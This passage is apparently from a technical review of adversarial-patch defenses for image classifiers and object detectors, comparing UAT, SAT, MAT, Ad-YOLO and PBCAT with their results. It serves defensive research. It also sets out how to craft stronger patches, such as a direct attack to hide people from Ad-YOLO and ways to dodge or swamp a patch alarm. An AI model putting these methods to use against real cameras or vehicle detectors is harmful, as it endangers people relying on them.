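The formulas differ only in the order of the maximum and the average. Suppose patch A causes a loss of 3.0 on a cat photo and 0.2 on a dog photo, and patch B causes 0.2 on the cat and 2.6 on the dog. An image-specific attacker uses A on the cat and B on the dog, for an average loss of 2.8. A universal attacker must use the same patch on both photos and does best with A, for an average loss of 1.6.

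The order also determines how much computation is needed. An image-specific search computes the gradient on one image at each step. A universal search needs gradients from many images, and enough steps for the patch to work on pictures it was not optimized on. *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues, 2018) used 10,000 steps on batches of 100 images, or a million image gradients, to make one universal patch. The training attack of Rao and colleagues computes 25 gradients per patch. The worst universal patch changes slightly after every weight update, so an exact method would have to repeat the whole search thousands of times.

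### Earlier shortcuts

The simplest way around this is to make the patches in advance. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection* (2022) describes a pool of patches optimized against the normal detector. Each training step has a 50% chance of adding a random patch from the pool, so training takes about as long as usual.

Pérolat and colleagues let the pool of patches grow. They treated training as a game between a classifier and a "conman" that makes patches, and adapted fictitious play, a game theory method in which each player responds to everything the opponent has done so far. The classifier trains for 5,000 steps on the clean images and all the patches in the pool, then the conman makes one new patch against the current classifier and adds it to the pool. On CIFAR100 and ImageNet, this gave much better accuracy under patches than normal training, with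 slightly lower accuracy on clean images. They tested each network on its newest patch, which it had not yet trained on, but they had made that patch by the same procedure as the others.

A network can learn to resist the stored patches without learning to resist new ones. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026), a universal patch made a model that labels infrared images misclassify people 94.3% of the time. Fine-tuning the model on randomly distorted versions of the patch cut this rate to 15.3%, but optimizing the patch again against the fine-tuned model raised it to 78.0%. The detector that Lee and colleagues trained on 50 fixed patches had the same weakness.

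*Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) describes a method, UAT, that keeps a single perturbation throughout training. After each weight update, UAT uses the current batch to move the perturbation one step along the sign of the gradient. One step can be enough because the weights change only slightly between updates, so the last perturbation is still nearly right for the new network. Shafahi and colleagues developed UAT for faint noise over the whole image. Under universal noise that changed each pixel value by at most 8 on the 256-level scale, a normally trained CIFAR10 network was 9.2% accurate and the UAT network was 91.8% accurate.

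Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, doubted that one slowly changing perturbation could keep up with the network. They proposed shared adversarial training (SAT), which computes new perturbations from scratch at every training step. It divides the batch into groups and runs PGD to find one perturbation for each group, so a batch of 128 images in groups of 64 needs only two. This takes about as much computation as making one perturbation per image. Each perturbation only has to work on its own group, so it is weaker than a truly universal perturbation.

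The search for a shared perturbation maximizes the average loss over a group of images. Because the cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, the search could raise this average by making the network extremely wrong about a few images while leaving the rest unaffected. Mummadi and colleagues therefore capped each image's loss at the value it reaches when the true label has a probability of 20%, so that making the network more wrong about that image no longer raises the average. Shafahi and colleagues capped the loss for the same reason.

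### The algorithm

Like UAT, MAT keeps patches from one training step to the next, and it runs several search steps per training step. It uses meta-learning to learn a starting point from which a short search finds a strong patch.

For Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the program begins by creating 1,000 patches. Each has its own target class, with five patches for every class, and starts as a training photo of that class shrunk to the size of the patch. Each also has a fixed step size, drawn at random between 0.0001 and 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Large steps explore widely, and small ones make fine adjustments. The program then does the following for each training image:

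1. Draw five patches from the pool at random, each with a random position.
2. Paste each into the image in turn and keep the one that causes the highest loss.
3. Refine that patch with five gradient steps toward its target class, using the same image and position each time.
4. Train the network to give the true label for the image with the refined patch.
5. Move the stored patch a quarter of the way toward the refined one.

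If $D$ is the stored patch and $d$ the refined one, the last step is

$$D \leftarrow 0.75\,D + 0.25\,d.$$

Suppose a pixel has a stored value of 0.40 in a patch with a step size of 0.02. If all five gradient steps increase it, the refined value is 0.50, and the network trains on an image with that refined value. The stored value becomes 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.425.

If the search on the next image to use this patch lowers the pixel at every step, the refined value is 0.325 and the stored value returns to 0.40. If the search raises the pixel again instead, the refined value is 0.525 and the stored value rises to 0.45. Changes that help on many images add up, while those that help on only one tend to cancel out, so a patch can become universal even though each search uses only one image.

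Each stored patch also keeps the changes from earlier uses. Training passes 75 times through 100,000 images, so it uses each patch about 7,500 times on average, with five gradient steps each time. The total computation is still close to that of image-specific training with five steps, because the only additions are the trial runs in step 2.

UAT is nearly a special case of this algorithm that stores one patch, refines it with one gradient step and replaces the stored patch with the refined one.

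### Results on Tiny ImageNet

Metzen and colleagues used the same 24 × 24 pixel patches as in their test of CutMix and let them cover the center of the image. They trained a ResNet from scratch with each method, adapting UAT and SAT to patches.

They then ran the same four universal attacks. Three started from random values, a real image, and a patch that had worked on the network earlier in training, and the fourth allowed only smooth patterns. This limit restricts the attacker but can make the search easier. The table gives accuracy averaged over five training runs.

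| Training | Clean | Random start | Image start | Smooth | Earlier patch | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 55% | 3% | 3% | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| Image-specific patches | 57% | 6% | 7% | 12% | 17% | 6% |
| SAT | 58% | 7% | 7% | 12% | 33% | 6% |
| UAT | 49% | 41% | 9% | 15% | 12% | 9% |
| MAT | 59% | 56% | 55% | 53% | 55% | 53% |

Under the worst attack, the MAT network lost only 6 points of accuracy, although the patch covered a seventh of the image. MAT also had the highest clean accuracy. Metzen and colleagues attribute this to regularization, which Rao and colleagues also suspected in their own networks.

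Testing with a single attack can be misleading, as the UAT row shows. If every test patch had started from random values, UAT's accuracy would have been 41%, the second-best result in the table, but it was only 9% when the patches started from a real image. UAT's one training patch also started from random values, and the network probably learned to resist the kinds of pattern that a search from there tends to reach. A search that starts from a real image reaches other patterns, which the network had never trained on.

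Patches made against the weaker defenses often resembled their target class. For example, one that made the SAT network classify a chimpanzee as a ladybug looked like a ladybug. Patches made against MAT contained no recognizable objects, and patches made for the other networks did not fool the MAT network.

### Which parts of the method matter

Metzen and colleagues changed one part of MAT at a time and repeated the attacks.

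| Version | Random start | Image start | Smooth | Earlier patch | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MAT | 56% | 55% | 53% | 55% | 53% |
| Pool starts from random values | 56% | 32% | 26% | 52% | 23% |
| No target classes | 56% | 56% | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| One patch drawn instead of the worst of five | 53% | 53% | 50% | 52% | 48% |
| One gradient step instead of five | 55% | 53% | 53% | 46% | 45% |
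| Stored patch moves all the way | 57% | 55% | 55% | 50% | 50% |

The patches' starting values matter most by far. When MAT's pool starts from random patches, MAT overfits in the same way as UAT, though less severely. The full version, whose patches start from photos, resists attacks equally well whether they start from photos or random values. The experiment did not test UAT with a photo as its starting patch, so part of UAT's failure may come from the random start rather than the single patch.

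The other changes each caused a loss of 3 to 8 points. Reducing the gradient steps from five to one caused the largest loss, mainly because it left the network vulnerable to patches from earlier in training. Drawing ten patches instead of five did not improve the results further.

A high score under gradient attacks can also come from gradient masking, where the network's gradients are uninformative and mislead the attack. A gradient-free attack should then succeed more often. Metzen and colleagues tested this with the random search from *Sparse-RS*. Accuracy was 57% for MAT, 27% for UAT, 26% for SAT, 23% for image-specific training and 5% for the normal network. Each network was more accurate under random search than under the strongest gradient attack, so there is no sign that masking produced MAT's 53%.

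MAT's lead was smaller but still clear when the attacker could add faint noise, limited to 20 on the 256-level scale, to the whole image. Under the worst universal noise, accuracy was 39% for MAT, 21% for image-specific training, 17% for UAT and 3% for the normal network. All three defenses lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 9 points, whereas only UAT had lowered it in the patch experiments.

### Phantom traffic lights

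Metzen and colleagues also trained YOLOv3 detectors to find traffic lights in road scenes from the Bosch Small Traffic Lights dataset. The patch measured 64 × 64 pixels in a 1280 × 704 image, or 0.45% of the area. It appeared at random positions but never overlapped a light.

With only four classes, they used a pool of 10 patches and three gradient steps, and drew one patch at a time. They attacked the trained detectors for 4,000 steps, starting from either a random patch or an image, with and without smoothing. They also tried three loss functions, one of which ignored false detections to focus the search on hiding real lights.

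The table gives mean recall (the share of real lights found) and mean average precision (mAP), both averaged over the classes. A detection needed an overlap of 0.1 to count as correct, so this scoring is more lenient than AP50. Every detector had a clean mAP of 0.41.

| Training | Recall under attack | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| UAT | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| MAT, pool starts from random values | 0.43 | 0.35 |
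| MAT, pool starts from image crops | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| MAT with one gradient step | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| MAT with one gradient step and one patch | 0.43 | 0.17 |

The normal detector's recall was 0.47 on clean images and fell by only 0.10 under attack, while its mAP fell sharply. Most of the drop in mAP therefore came from lights that the detector falsely reported on or near the patch. A car that relied on this detector might brake for a red light that does not exist.

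All the adversarially trained detectors found nearly as many real lights under attack as they did without one, and they differed mainly in how many phantoms they reported. UAT again looked much better against random starts (0.40 mAP) than against smooth patches (0.26 mAP). A pool of 10 patches with one gradient step did no better than UAT, and the score rose to 0.35 only with three steps.

Patches optimized against the hardened detectors often looked like traffic lights. Some of the remaining false detections may be hard to avoid, because a detector that ignored anything resembling a small traffic light would miss real ones. Against the detector trained with image crops, searches from different starting points ended in similar red and cyan patterns that did little harm. This makes it less likely that a longer search would find a much stronger patch.

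These results are for patches beside the lights, so they give little evidence about a sticker on the light itself or about hiding attacks like that of Thys and colleagues, where the patch is on the object.

### Does image-specific training already cover universal patches?

Rao and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 network only on image-specific patches. A universal patch caused almost no errors on this network, and the robust test error was 9.1%. In the experiment on Tiny ImageNet, image-specific training resulted in an error of 94%.

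In theory, image-specific training should be enough, but only if its search finds patches close to the worst. Mummadi and colleagues proved that the worst universal perturbation can never do more harm on average than the worst image-specific ones, because an image-specific attacker can choose the same perturbation for every image. The cat and dog example shows the same thing, with 1.6 for the universal patch and 2.8 for the image-specific ones. This result guarantees resistance to universal patches only if the network resists the worst image-specific patches, which a weak search may miss during training.

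By the same inequality, if a universal patch leaves a network with 6% accuracy, the best image-specific patches must leave it with 6% or less. The Tiny ImageNet network had therefore never become robust to either kind of patch, and the question is why its training failed when that of Rao and colleagues partly succeeded.

| | Rao and colleagues | Metzen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | CIFAR10, 32 × 32, 10 classes | Tiny ImageNet, 64 × 64, 200 classes |
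| Patch | 8 × 8, 6.25% of the image | 24 × 24, 14% of the image |
| Position | Never over the center | Center allowed |
| Steps per training patch | 25 | 5 |
| Universal attack | Result given for one target class | Worst of four attacks, many settings |

The training search on Tiny ImageNet was much weaker. It took a fifth as many steps and had to set 1,728 values instead of 192. Its step sizes were also tiny for most images, because Metzen and colleagues drew them evenly on a logarithmic scale from the same range as for MAT. Half of them were below about 0.003. Five steps of that size change each value in the patch by at most 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the patch stays almost identical to its initial random noise. Small steps work for MAT because its patches keep their progress from one image to the next, whereas image-specific patches start again for each image.

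For many images, this baseline was therefore close to training on random patches, which had given almost no protection on CIFAR10. Larger steps alone might not have fixed it, since SAT used steps of 0.2, enough to take a pixel from black to white in five steps, and also ended at 6%. Metzen and colleagues note that PGD from a random start would need very many steps to match MAT's patches. Their result is good evidence against image-specific training with little compute, but only weak evidence against it in general. Wu and colleagues, who used up to 50 steps per rectangle, also found that their networks resisted universal patches.

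The attack used by Rao and colleagues was probably also weak. An undefended network still classified a quarter of the images correctly under it, although the smaller patch may partly explain this. Metzen and colleagues found that most settings of the random-start attack did little to the networks trained with image-specific patches or SAT, and only a few settings broke them. An attacker who tried only one setting would most likely have judged those networks robust.

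The CIFAR10 network's true error under universal patches is at least the 9.1% that Rao and colleagues measured. It can be no higher than the network's error under the best image-specific patches, which is at least 45.1%. Running the four attacks from the Tiny ImageNet experiment on this network would narrow the range.

Results are similar for faint noise. Shafahi and colleagues found that image-specific training with a limit of 8 raised a CIFAR10 network's accuracy under universal noise from 9.2% to 86.1%. Pérolat and colleagues saw no gain on CIFAR10 at a limit of 16, and accuracy on Tiny ImageNet rose only from 3% to 21% at a limit of 20. Shafahi and colleagues write that image-specific training takes too much computation to use on large datasets. They also write that it is not effective against larger perturbations, which would include a patch covering 14% of the image.

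Training on universal noise, however, does not protect a network against image-specific noise. One of the networks that Shafahi and colleagues trained on universal noise was 91.8% accurate under universal noise but only 17.2% accurate under image-specific noise. Another, trained with a different rule for updating the noise, fell from 91.6% to 2.6%. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that this happens because image-specific noise can erase details of the picture, such as the edges of a window, while universal noise can only add misleading patterns. The gradient attacks that Metzen and colleagues ran on MAT all used universal patches or universal noise, so an attacker who knows the exact scene, such as the view of a fixed camera, may still be able to fool a network trained with MAT.

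## Teaching a detector to recognize the patch as an object

Patch adversarial training usually teaches a model to give the same output it would give without the patch. Ji and colleagues also trained YOLOv2 to detect the patch itself. Their detector, Ad-YOLO, adds a patch class to YOLOv2's existing categories. Given a picture of a person holding an adversarial patch, it should draw one box labeled "person" and a smaller one labeled "patch".

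In the original paper's tests, Ad-YOLO resisted patches much better than detectors retrained on patches but not given a patch class. Two other groups later rebuilt the method on different detectors and got much weaker results.

### One more number per box

YOLOv2 describes each box with five numbers for position, size and objectness, plus a score for each of $n$ classes. Ad-YOLO adds a score for the patch class, for a total of $5+n+1$. With the 20 classes of the Pascal VOC dataset, each box has 26 numbers instead of 25, and each grid cell, which predicts five boxes, outputs 130 numbers instead of 125. Ji and colleagues left all the other layers unchanged, so the detector runs at almost the same speed and needs no second network to look for patches.

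The design depends on YOLOv2's ability to detect two objects in the same place. If someone holds a patch in front of their chest, the centers of the person's box and the patch's box may fall in the same grid cell. Each cell has five boxes of different shapes, so a tall one can fit the person and a small one the patch. Non-max suppression keeps both because they overlap too little. If the person's box measures 100 × 250 pixels and the patch's box 40 × 40, their IoU is 1,600/25,000, or about 0.06.

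### Two labels for the same spot

Ad-YOLO trains on clean images from VOC and the Inria pedestrian dataset, and on Inria images with patches pasted in. Let $y$ be the original labels of image $x$, and let $y^{+}$ be the same labels plus a box marked "patch". The training examples are

$$(x',y')=\begin{cases}(x,\;y) & \text{for a clean image,}\\ (A(d,x,t),\;y^{+}) & \text{for an image with patch } d,\end{cases}$$

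where $A$ pastes in the patch with a random transformation $t$, and the weights $\theta$ minimize the average loss $\mathbb{E}[L_\theta(x',y')]$. This objective has no inner maximization. The patches come from a collection made beforehand, so nobody generates new ones against Ad-YOLO while it learns.

$L_\theta$ is YOLOv2's usual loss with the patch score added to the class scores. It penalizes errors in the position and size of a box, in its objectness and in its class. For a person with a patch, it pulls the outputs toward these targets:

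| Output | Box on the person | Box on the patch | Box on empty background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectness | high | high | 0 |
| "Person" score | 1 | 0 | not trained |
| "Patch" score | 0 | 1 | not trained |

Keeping the person's label matters as much as adding the new class. If a developer replaced the person's label with the patch label, the person's box would match no labeled object, and the loss would push its objectness toward zero, as it does for background. The detector would learn to overlook anyone carrying a patch, which is what the attacker wants. With both labels in place, the network has to find the person from whatever the patch leaves uncovered, such as the head and legs.

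Finding the patch does not guarantee that the detector finds the person either, because the two boxes are separate outputs. Ji and colleagues saw Ad-YOLO miss some patches in crowded pictures where people overlapped, yet still find the people. Locating patches more accurately also does not guarantee better protection in defenses that paint over the patch before running the detector. Zheng and colleagues found that NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet, which was only average at locating them, protected people best.

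### The patch collection

Ji and colleagues wanted effective and varied training patches. They generated the patches with the attack of Thys and colleagues and varied them by attacking several versions of the detector.

1. Train YOLOv2 on VOC and call it model 0.
2. Optimize patches against the current model on the Inria pedestrians.
3. Paste these patches at random onto the Inria images and retrain YOLOv2 on them together with VOC.
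4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are three retrained models, numbered 1 to 3.
5. Attack each of the four models five times from different starting patterns, and save ten patches at equal intervals during each attack.

The 20 attacks yielded 200 patches. Ji and colleagues trained Ad-YOLO on 160 of them and kept 40 for testing.

The collection is less varied than its size suggests. Ten patches from one attack are stages of the same optimization, and Ji and colleagues noted that patches made against the same model look fairly similar, while those made against different models differ greatly. If they picked the 40 test patches at random, nearly all of them had similar patches from the same attack in the training set. Even if they held out whole attacks, the test patches were made against the same four models, and with the same method, as the training patches.

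### Ad-YOLO's own tests

Adding the patch class reduced accuracy on ordinary images only slightly. On the VOC test set, mean average precision fell from 73.05 to 72.35. Scores for individual classes rose or fell by up to about 3.7 points, so the average probably hides some chance variation. The score for people fell from 78.70 to 77.67.

Ad-YOLO found patches in the Inria test images with an average precision of 83.91, even though neither the people nor the patches had appeared in training. Its average precision for people was 79.70 with training images and training patches, 78.70 with only the people new, 78.63 with only the patches new, and 77.82 with both new.

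For the main comparison, Ji and colleagues used a white-box attack, optimizing a new patch against each model. The table gives average precision for detecting people.

| Model | Patch class | No attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (model 0) | no | 88.03 | 33.93 |
| Model 1 | no | 86.44 | 58.62 |
| Model 2 | no | 87.45 | 56.38 |
| Model 3 | no | 87.00 | 61.65 |
| Ad-YOLO | yes | 86.58 | 80.31 |

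Under attack, Ad-YOLO scored 46 points higher than YOLOv2. Model 3 scored 28 points higher than YOLOv2 without a patch class, so about 18 points of Ad-YOLO's gain remain to be explained.

### What else changed along with the class

Ad-YOLO differs from model 3 in its training patches as well as its last layer. The retrained models learned from the patches of each successive cycle, while Ad-YOLO learned from 160 patches made against all four models. Training on more patches, or on more varied ones, could explain part of the gain. The missing control is a YOLOv2 trained on the same 160 patches but without the patch class.

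Experiments by Bayer and colleagues suggest that the choice of patches alone can matter a lot. They ran five cycles of attacking and retraining YOLOv10, without a patch class. In each cycle, they made one or three new patches and trained on either the newest patches only or all the patches so far.

Detectors retrained on one new patch per cycle, without the old ones, remained about equally vulnerable throughout. With three new patches per cycle and no old ones, each detector resisted the patches it had just trained on, but the next detector in the series resisted them less well. Keeping the old patches prevented this forgetting. Detectors trained on three patches per cycle, with the old ones kept, did best overall, although Bayer and colleagues concluded that retraining alone was not enough.

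Model 2 was slightly weaker than model 1 in the Ad-YOLO experiments, possibly because of the same forgetting. Ad-YOLO would have avoided this because its collection covered every cycle. Lee and colleagues similarly warn that a detector trained on too few patches can keep blind spots for certain positions and angles.

If the training patches were all on people, the detector could also have learned to treat a patch as a sign of a person, as may have happened with the detector that Lee and colleagues trained on 50 patches. That would raise the score in every test above, because people wore the patches there too, but it could make the detector report nonexistent people around a patch on a wall. Bayer and colleagues guarded against this in their evaluation by also pasting patches at random positions in about half of the images. Ji and colleagues reported no test with patches away from people.

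### What the white-box attack tried to hide

Ad-YOLO's score of 80.31 under white-box attack is hard to reconcile with its other scores. Unseen patches made against other models lowered its score to 77.82, and its own training patches lowered it to 79.70. A patch optimized against Ad-YOLO should lower the score at least as much, since a white-box attacker could reuse one of the older patches. The gap is small, and differences in how the patches were placed might account for it, but it suggests that the attack's optimization stalled.

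The attack's loss is a likely reason. Ji and colleagues minimized objectness, as Thys and colleagues did in the original attack, which lowers the highest objectness score in the image, whatever the class. That score normally belongs to a person, but Ad-YOLO also treats the patch as an object, so the patch's box may have the highest score.

Suppose the box on the patch has an objectness of 0.95 and the box on the person 0.80. The loss depends only on the higher score, so the optimizer changes the pattern to make the patch harder to detect and gets no signal about the person until the patch's score falls below 0.80. But the test measured only whether the detector found people. Although the attack's loss left out the patch class score, it still worked against detection of the patch through objectness, and this may have used optimization steps that would otherwise have gone toward hiding the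 person.

A more direct attack would lower the product of objectness and the "person" score only for boxes that cover the person, and would not need to hide the patch from the detector. It could also exploit the new class by making the detector label the person's whole box "patch", much as YOLOv2 reported a teddy bear in the experiments of Thys and colleagues. Ji and colleagues tried neither variation, so 80.31 measures resistance to only one attack, which was better suited to YOLOv2 than to Ad-YOLO.

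The 77.82 is therefore the safer figure, but it may still be too high because it averages over 40 patches pasted at random, and a real attacker would print the most effective one.

### Rebuilt on Faster R-CNN

In the *PBCAT* experiments, Li and colleagues compared Ad-YOLO with other patch defenses. They replaced YOLOv2 with Faster R-CNN so that every defense protected the same detector, and they attacked each defended detector adaptively. The table gives AP50 for people.

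| Faster R-CNN | No attack | Hiding patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| With patch class | 90.0 | 39.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The patch class added 1.7 points under the hiding patch, compared with 46 in the original tests. Against the two clothing textures it did nothing. The undefended detectors were similarly vulnerable in the two studies, at 33.93 for YOLOv2 and 37.3 for Faster R-CNN, so the difference is not that one of them started from a much stronger position. Several other things could explain it:

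- **The detector.** Faster R-CNN uses objectness only in its first stage, to choose regions worth examining. A second stage then classifies each region and gives the final score. The patch class belongs in the second stage, and it can't recover a person whose region the first stage has dropped.
- **The attack.** Because the final score on Faster R-CNN comes from the classifier, an attacker would naturally lower the "person" score directly. The patch's own box would not then distract the optimizer, as it may have done on Ad-YOLO.
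- **The reconstruction.** Ji and colleagues had released no code, so Li and colleagues worked from the paper's description. Small choices about how often to add patches, or how to label them, may have differed.
- **The training.** The rebuilt detector lost 6.2 points on clean Inria images, against less than 2 in the original. On the clean images of the clothing test, however, it gained 3.8 points, so the training did not damage the detector in general.

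If the attack is the main reason, Ad-YOLO's original score was inflated, and a similar attack on YOLOv2 would lower it too. If the detector or the reconstruction is the main reason, the method may work on YOLOv2 but not carry over easily. Running the more direct attack on the original Ad-YOLO would distinguish between these explanations.

### Rebuilt again, beside plain adversarial training

In *KDAT* (2025), Yerushalmi Levi, Grolman and colleagues reimplemented the method on Faster R-CNN and DETR, a transformer-based detector. They compared it with adversarial training that had no patch class, which is closer to the control that the original experiments lacked. They fine-tuned the detectors on COCO images with DPatch and tested them on DPatch and two other patch attacks, Google's patch (the attack of Brown and colleagues) and masked PGD.

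The table gives mean average precision over all classes at an IoU of 0.5. The clean column averages the results on three sets of images, one per attack.

| Detector | Training | Clean | DPatch | Google's patch | Masked PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | Normal | 55.7 | 35.2 | 31.0 | 32.7 |
| DETR | Adversarial, no patch class | 55.8 | 47.0 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| DETR | Patch class | 56.4 | 47.5 | 42.9 | 40.1 |
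| Faster R-CNN | Normal | 49.9 | 22.9 | 16.4 | 22.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | Adversarial, no patch class | 34.7 | 28.5 | 20.1 | 32.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | Patch class | 39.2 | 33.4 | 30.9 | 33.1 |

On DETR, the patch class added almost nothing to the gains from adversarial training. On Faster R-CNN, it helped by 5 and 11 points on two attacks and by half a point on the third. This detector's clean accuracy also fell less with the patch class, though both kinds of training lowered it by over 10 points.

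These results suggest that the patch class itself helps modestly, but the control is imperfect. The plain baseline generated its training attacks using PGD with settings from another paper, so the two methods may have trained on different patches. The normal detectors also look worse than they are, because the test included only images on which the attack had succeeded against them. Every defense faced the same ready-made patches, so the scores give little evidence of how the defenses would perform against an attacker who knows about the patch class.

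A separate test on Inria pedestrians went worse. Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues trained the patch-class version of Faster R-CNN on three natural-looking patches, and its AP50 on clean images fell from 95.1 to 75.0. The patches used in training lowered the score only slightly further, to 72–73. But under the objectness patch of Thys and colleagues, which it had not seen, it scored 32.6, worse than the undefended detector's 42.7. The small training set may explain much of the lost accuracy, since it had only 200 images, while Ad-YOLO trained on all of VOC and Inria.

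### Ad_YOLO+ for drones and cars

Ad-YOLO was trained on patches on pedestrians. When a drone or self-driving car follows another vehicle, the distance between them changes, so a patch on the target changes size and position in the camera image. Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani (2025) adapted Ad-YOLO to this task in *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation* and called the result Ad_YOLO+.

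They started from YOLOv5x, the largest of five YOLOv5 networks, and added a patch detection layer at the end. To make the training images, they ran an ordinary YOLOv5 on aerial photographs from the VisDrone dataset and pasted a patch, scaled to 30% of the object's box, over each object it found. They merged these images with COCO. They first trained the network on COCO without the patch layer, then trained it with the layer on batches of 80% clean and 20% patched images.

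In simulated scenes, Ad_YOLO+ reached an AP50 of 71.44 on the tracked targets, compared with 8.76 for YOLOv5s, the second-smallest network in the YOLOv5 family. It detected the patches with an AP50 of 85.35 on its adversarial dataset. It processed 18 images per second, about the same as an ordinary YOLOv5x.

The 63-point gap overstates what the patch class achieved. The two detectors differ greatly in size, and Gu and colleagues found that their patches worked well on the YOLOv5 version they were made for but transferred poorly to the others. An undefended YOLOv5x might therefore also have resisted patches made for YOLOv5s fairly well. In a direct comparison with Ad-YOLO, the advantage was much smaller, at 2.28 points under attack and 2.61 points on clean images.

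Gu and colleagues call their attack adaptive because the patch follows the target and changes size with it, not because it is optimized against the defense. The patches in their tests came from ordinary YOLOv5 networks. Gu and colleagues also call the accuracy under attack "provable", but they measured it on particular patches and give no argument that covers every possible patch. PatchCleanser gives such an argument for its masks.

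Accuracy was highest, at 80.18%, when the target stood still. It fell by only 1.71 points when the target moved and the patch was the same size as in training, but it dropped sharply when the patch covered 50% of the target. Ad_YOLO+ also failed to detect patches that Gu and colleagues had optimized on other image collections, such as COCO and ImageNet, and placed on various kinds of objects.

### Hiding the person and the patch

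A patch class can make an attack harder if someone acts on it. Suppose a security camera raises an alarm whenever it detects an adversarial patch. An intruder must then keep two scores below the detector's threshold, the one for the person and the one for the patch. In symbols, the attacker looks for a pattern $d$ that minimizes

$$s_{\text{person}}(d)+\lambda\, s_{\text{patch}}(d),$$

where each $s$ is the highest final score of any box of that class, and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about the alarm. If nobody looks at the patch boxes, $\lambda$ can be zero and the dilemma disappears. Average precision for people, the measure in all the tests above, corresponds to that case.

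When detecting a patch raises an alarm, the attacker's goals of hiding the person and hiding the patch can conflict. A pattern strong enough to hide a person tends to contain unusual, high-contrast shapes, which also make it recognizable as a patch. If the detection threshold is 0.4, one pattern might lower the person's score to 0.1 but have a patch score of 0.9, while a milder one might lower the patch score to 0.2 but leave the person's at 0.5. The detector reports an object in both cases, so the attacker needs a pattern that keeps both scores below 0.4.

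Ordinary patches are easy to recognize. In *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021), a small ResNet-18 classifier trained on 500 patched images and 500 clean ones told the two apart with 90% accuracy. That result motivated the design of patches that are harder to detect. A defense can also look for stored patterns of known patches, but according to *We Can Always Catch You* (2021), this works only for known attacks, and an attacker who knows about the defense might get around it.

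An attacker may be able to meet both conditions at once. Zheng and colleagues tested this on two defenses that find patches and blank them out, NAPGuard and a version of Ad-YOLO. They added the patch finder's output to the attack's loss, which weakened both defenses. The second condition still rules out some of the patterns that hide a person best. How much this weakens attacks on the original Ad-YOLO, where one network detects both people and patches, remains untested.

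An alarm also has to stay quiet when there is no attack. Ji and colleagues measured how well Ad-YOLO finds patches in images that contain them, but not how often it reports a patch on a printed T-shirt, a poster or a colorful bag. An operator who gets many false alarms will start to ignore them, and an attacker could cause this by putting harmless patch-like prints in front of the camera before the real attack.

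## Combining patches with faint noise to train object detectors

Patch-based composite adversarial training (PBCAT) computes its patches against the current detector during training, whereas Ji and colleagues made Ad-YOLO's training patches in advance. PBCAT also adds faint noise to the whole image. Li and colleagues designed it to resist both small patches and adversarial textures, the clothing patterns that defeated all ten patch defenses in their comparison. PBCAT does not train the detector on these textures.

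### Several objects in one image

A training attack on a classifier needs one patch per image. A photograph in COCO may contain a dozen labeled objects, and PBCAT assumes that an attacker can put a patch on each of them. Li and colleagues estimate that the number of network passes needed for DOA, MAT or the position search of Rao and colleagues would grow in proportion to the number of objects. Lee and colleagues trained on a stored pool of patches for a similar reason. They judged it impractical to make a new patch at every step because a detector's training images allow so many combinations of patch positions.

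Part of this computation is avoidable. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel in the image, so an attack can improve the patches on all the objects at once. Searching for positions is harder to do for all the objects at once, because if several patches move together, you can't tell from the change in total loss which move helped. PBCAT uses the shared backward pass and skips the position search.

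### When the patch gives the box away

Hiding attacks usually place the patch at a fixed spot relative to the person, and a training program could do the same. Suppose it always centers a square patch in the person's bounding box, with sides one fifth as long as the box's diagonal. A 100 × 250 pixel box has a diagonal of about 269 pixels, so the patch is about 54 pixels wide. A detector that learns this rule can get the box's center from the patch's center, and the box's diagonal by multiplying the patch's width by five. It then needs only the box's proportions, which vary little among people standing up.

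Training would reward this detector for measuring the patch instead of finding the person, a problem Li and colleagues call information leakage. To reduce it, PBCAT picks the patch's center at random from a bell curve around the middle of the box. It also adds a patch to each object with only a 50% chance, mainly to preserve accuracy on objects without one.

Random placement keeps the patch from revealing the exact box, but the patch's size still depends on the box's diagonal, and strong patches appear only on objects. A detector could therefore learn to treat a patch as a sign of a person, as Ad-YOLO may have done. *Detectors Learn the Wrong Thing* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with adversarial textures.

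Their own method, InsCAT, includes the texture without a person as a negative example. It also trains the detector to produce similar internal features for the same person with and without adversarial clothing. On texture-only images, InsCAT had a false detection rate of 7.3%, compared with 46.9% for AT-Mix, another form of adversarial training. On rendered scenes from nuScenes, a driving dataset, InsCAT averaged an AP of 82.3 under attack, 11.1 points above the strongest baseline, so removing the shortcut did not weaken the defense.

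The tests of PBCAT always put the patch or texture on an object, so they can't reveal this shortcut.

### One training step

PBCAT handles a batch of images as follows.

1. For each object that is to carry a patch, choose a random position and mark out a square whose side is about 0.28 times the diagonal of the box.
2. Divide the square into a grid of 8 × 8 sub-patches.
3. Run the detector forward and backward once to get the gradient of its loss for every pixel.
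4. Average the size of the gradient within each sub-patch, and keep the 32 sub-patches with the highest averages.
5. Move the pixels in the kept sub-patches by 8/255 along the sign of the gradient, up to a total change of 64/255.
6. Move every pixel in the image along the sign of the gradient as well, up to a total change of 4/255.

The same backward pass supplies the update of the detector's weights, and the program repeats the cycle eight times on each batch. In symbols, the change to the image is

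$$\delta = \delta_p\odot M+\delta_g,\qquad |\delta_p|\le \tfrac{64}{255},\quad |\delta_g|\le\tfrac{4}{255},$$

where $\delta_p$ is the patch, $\delta_g$ is the noise, and the mask $M$ equals 1 in the kept sub-patches and 0 everywhere else.

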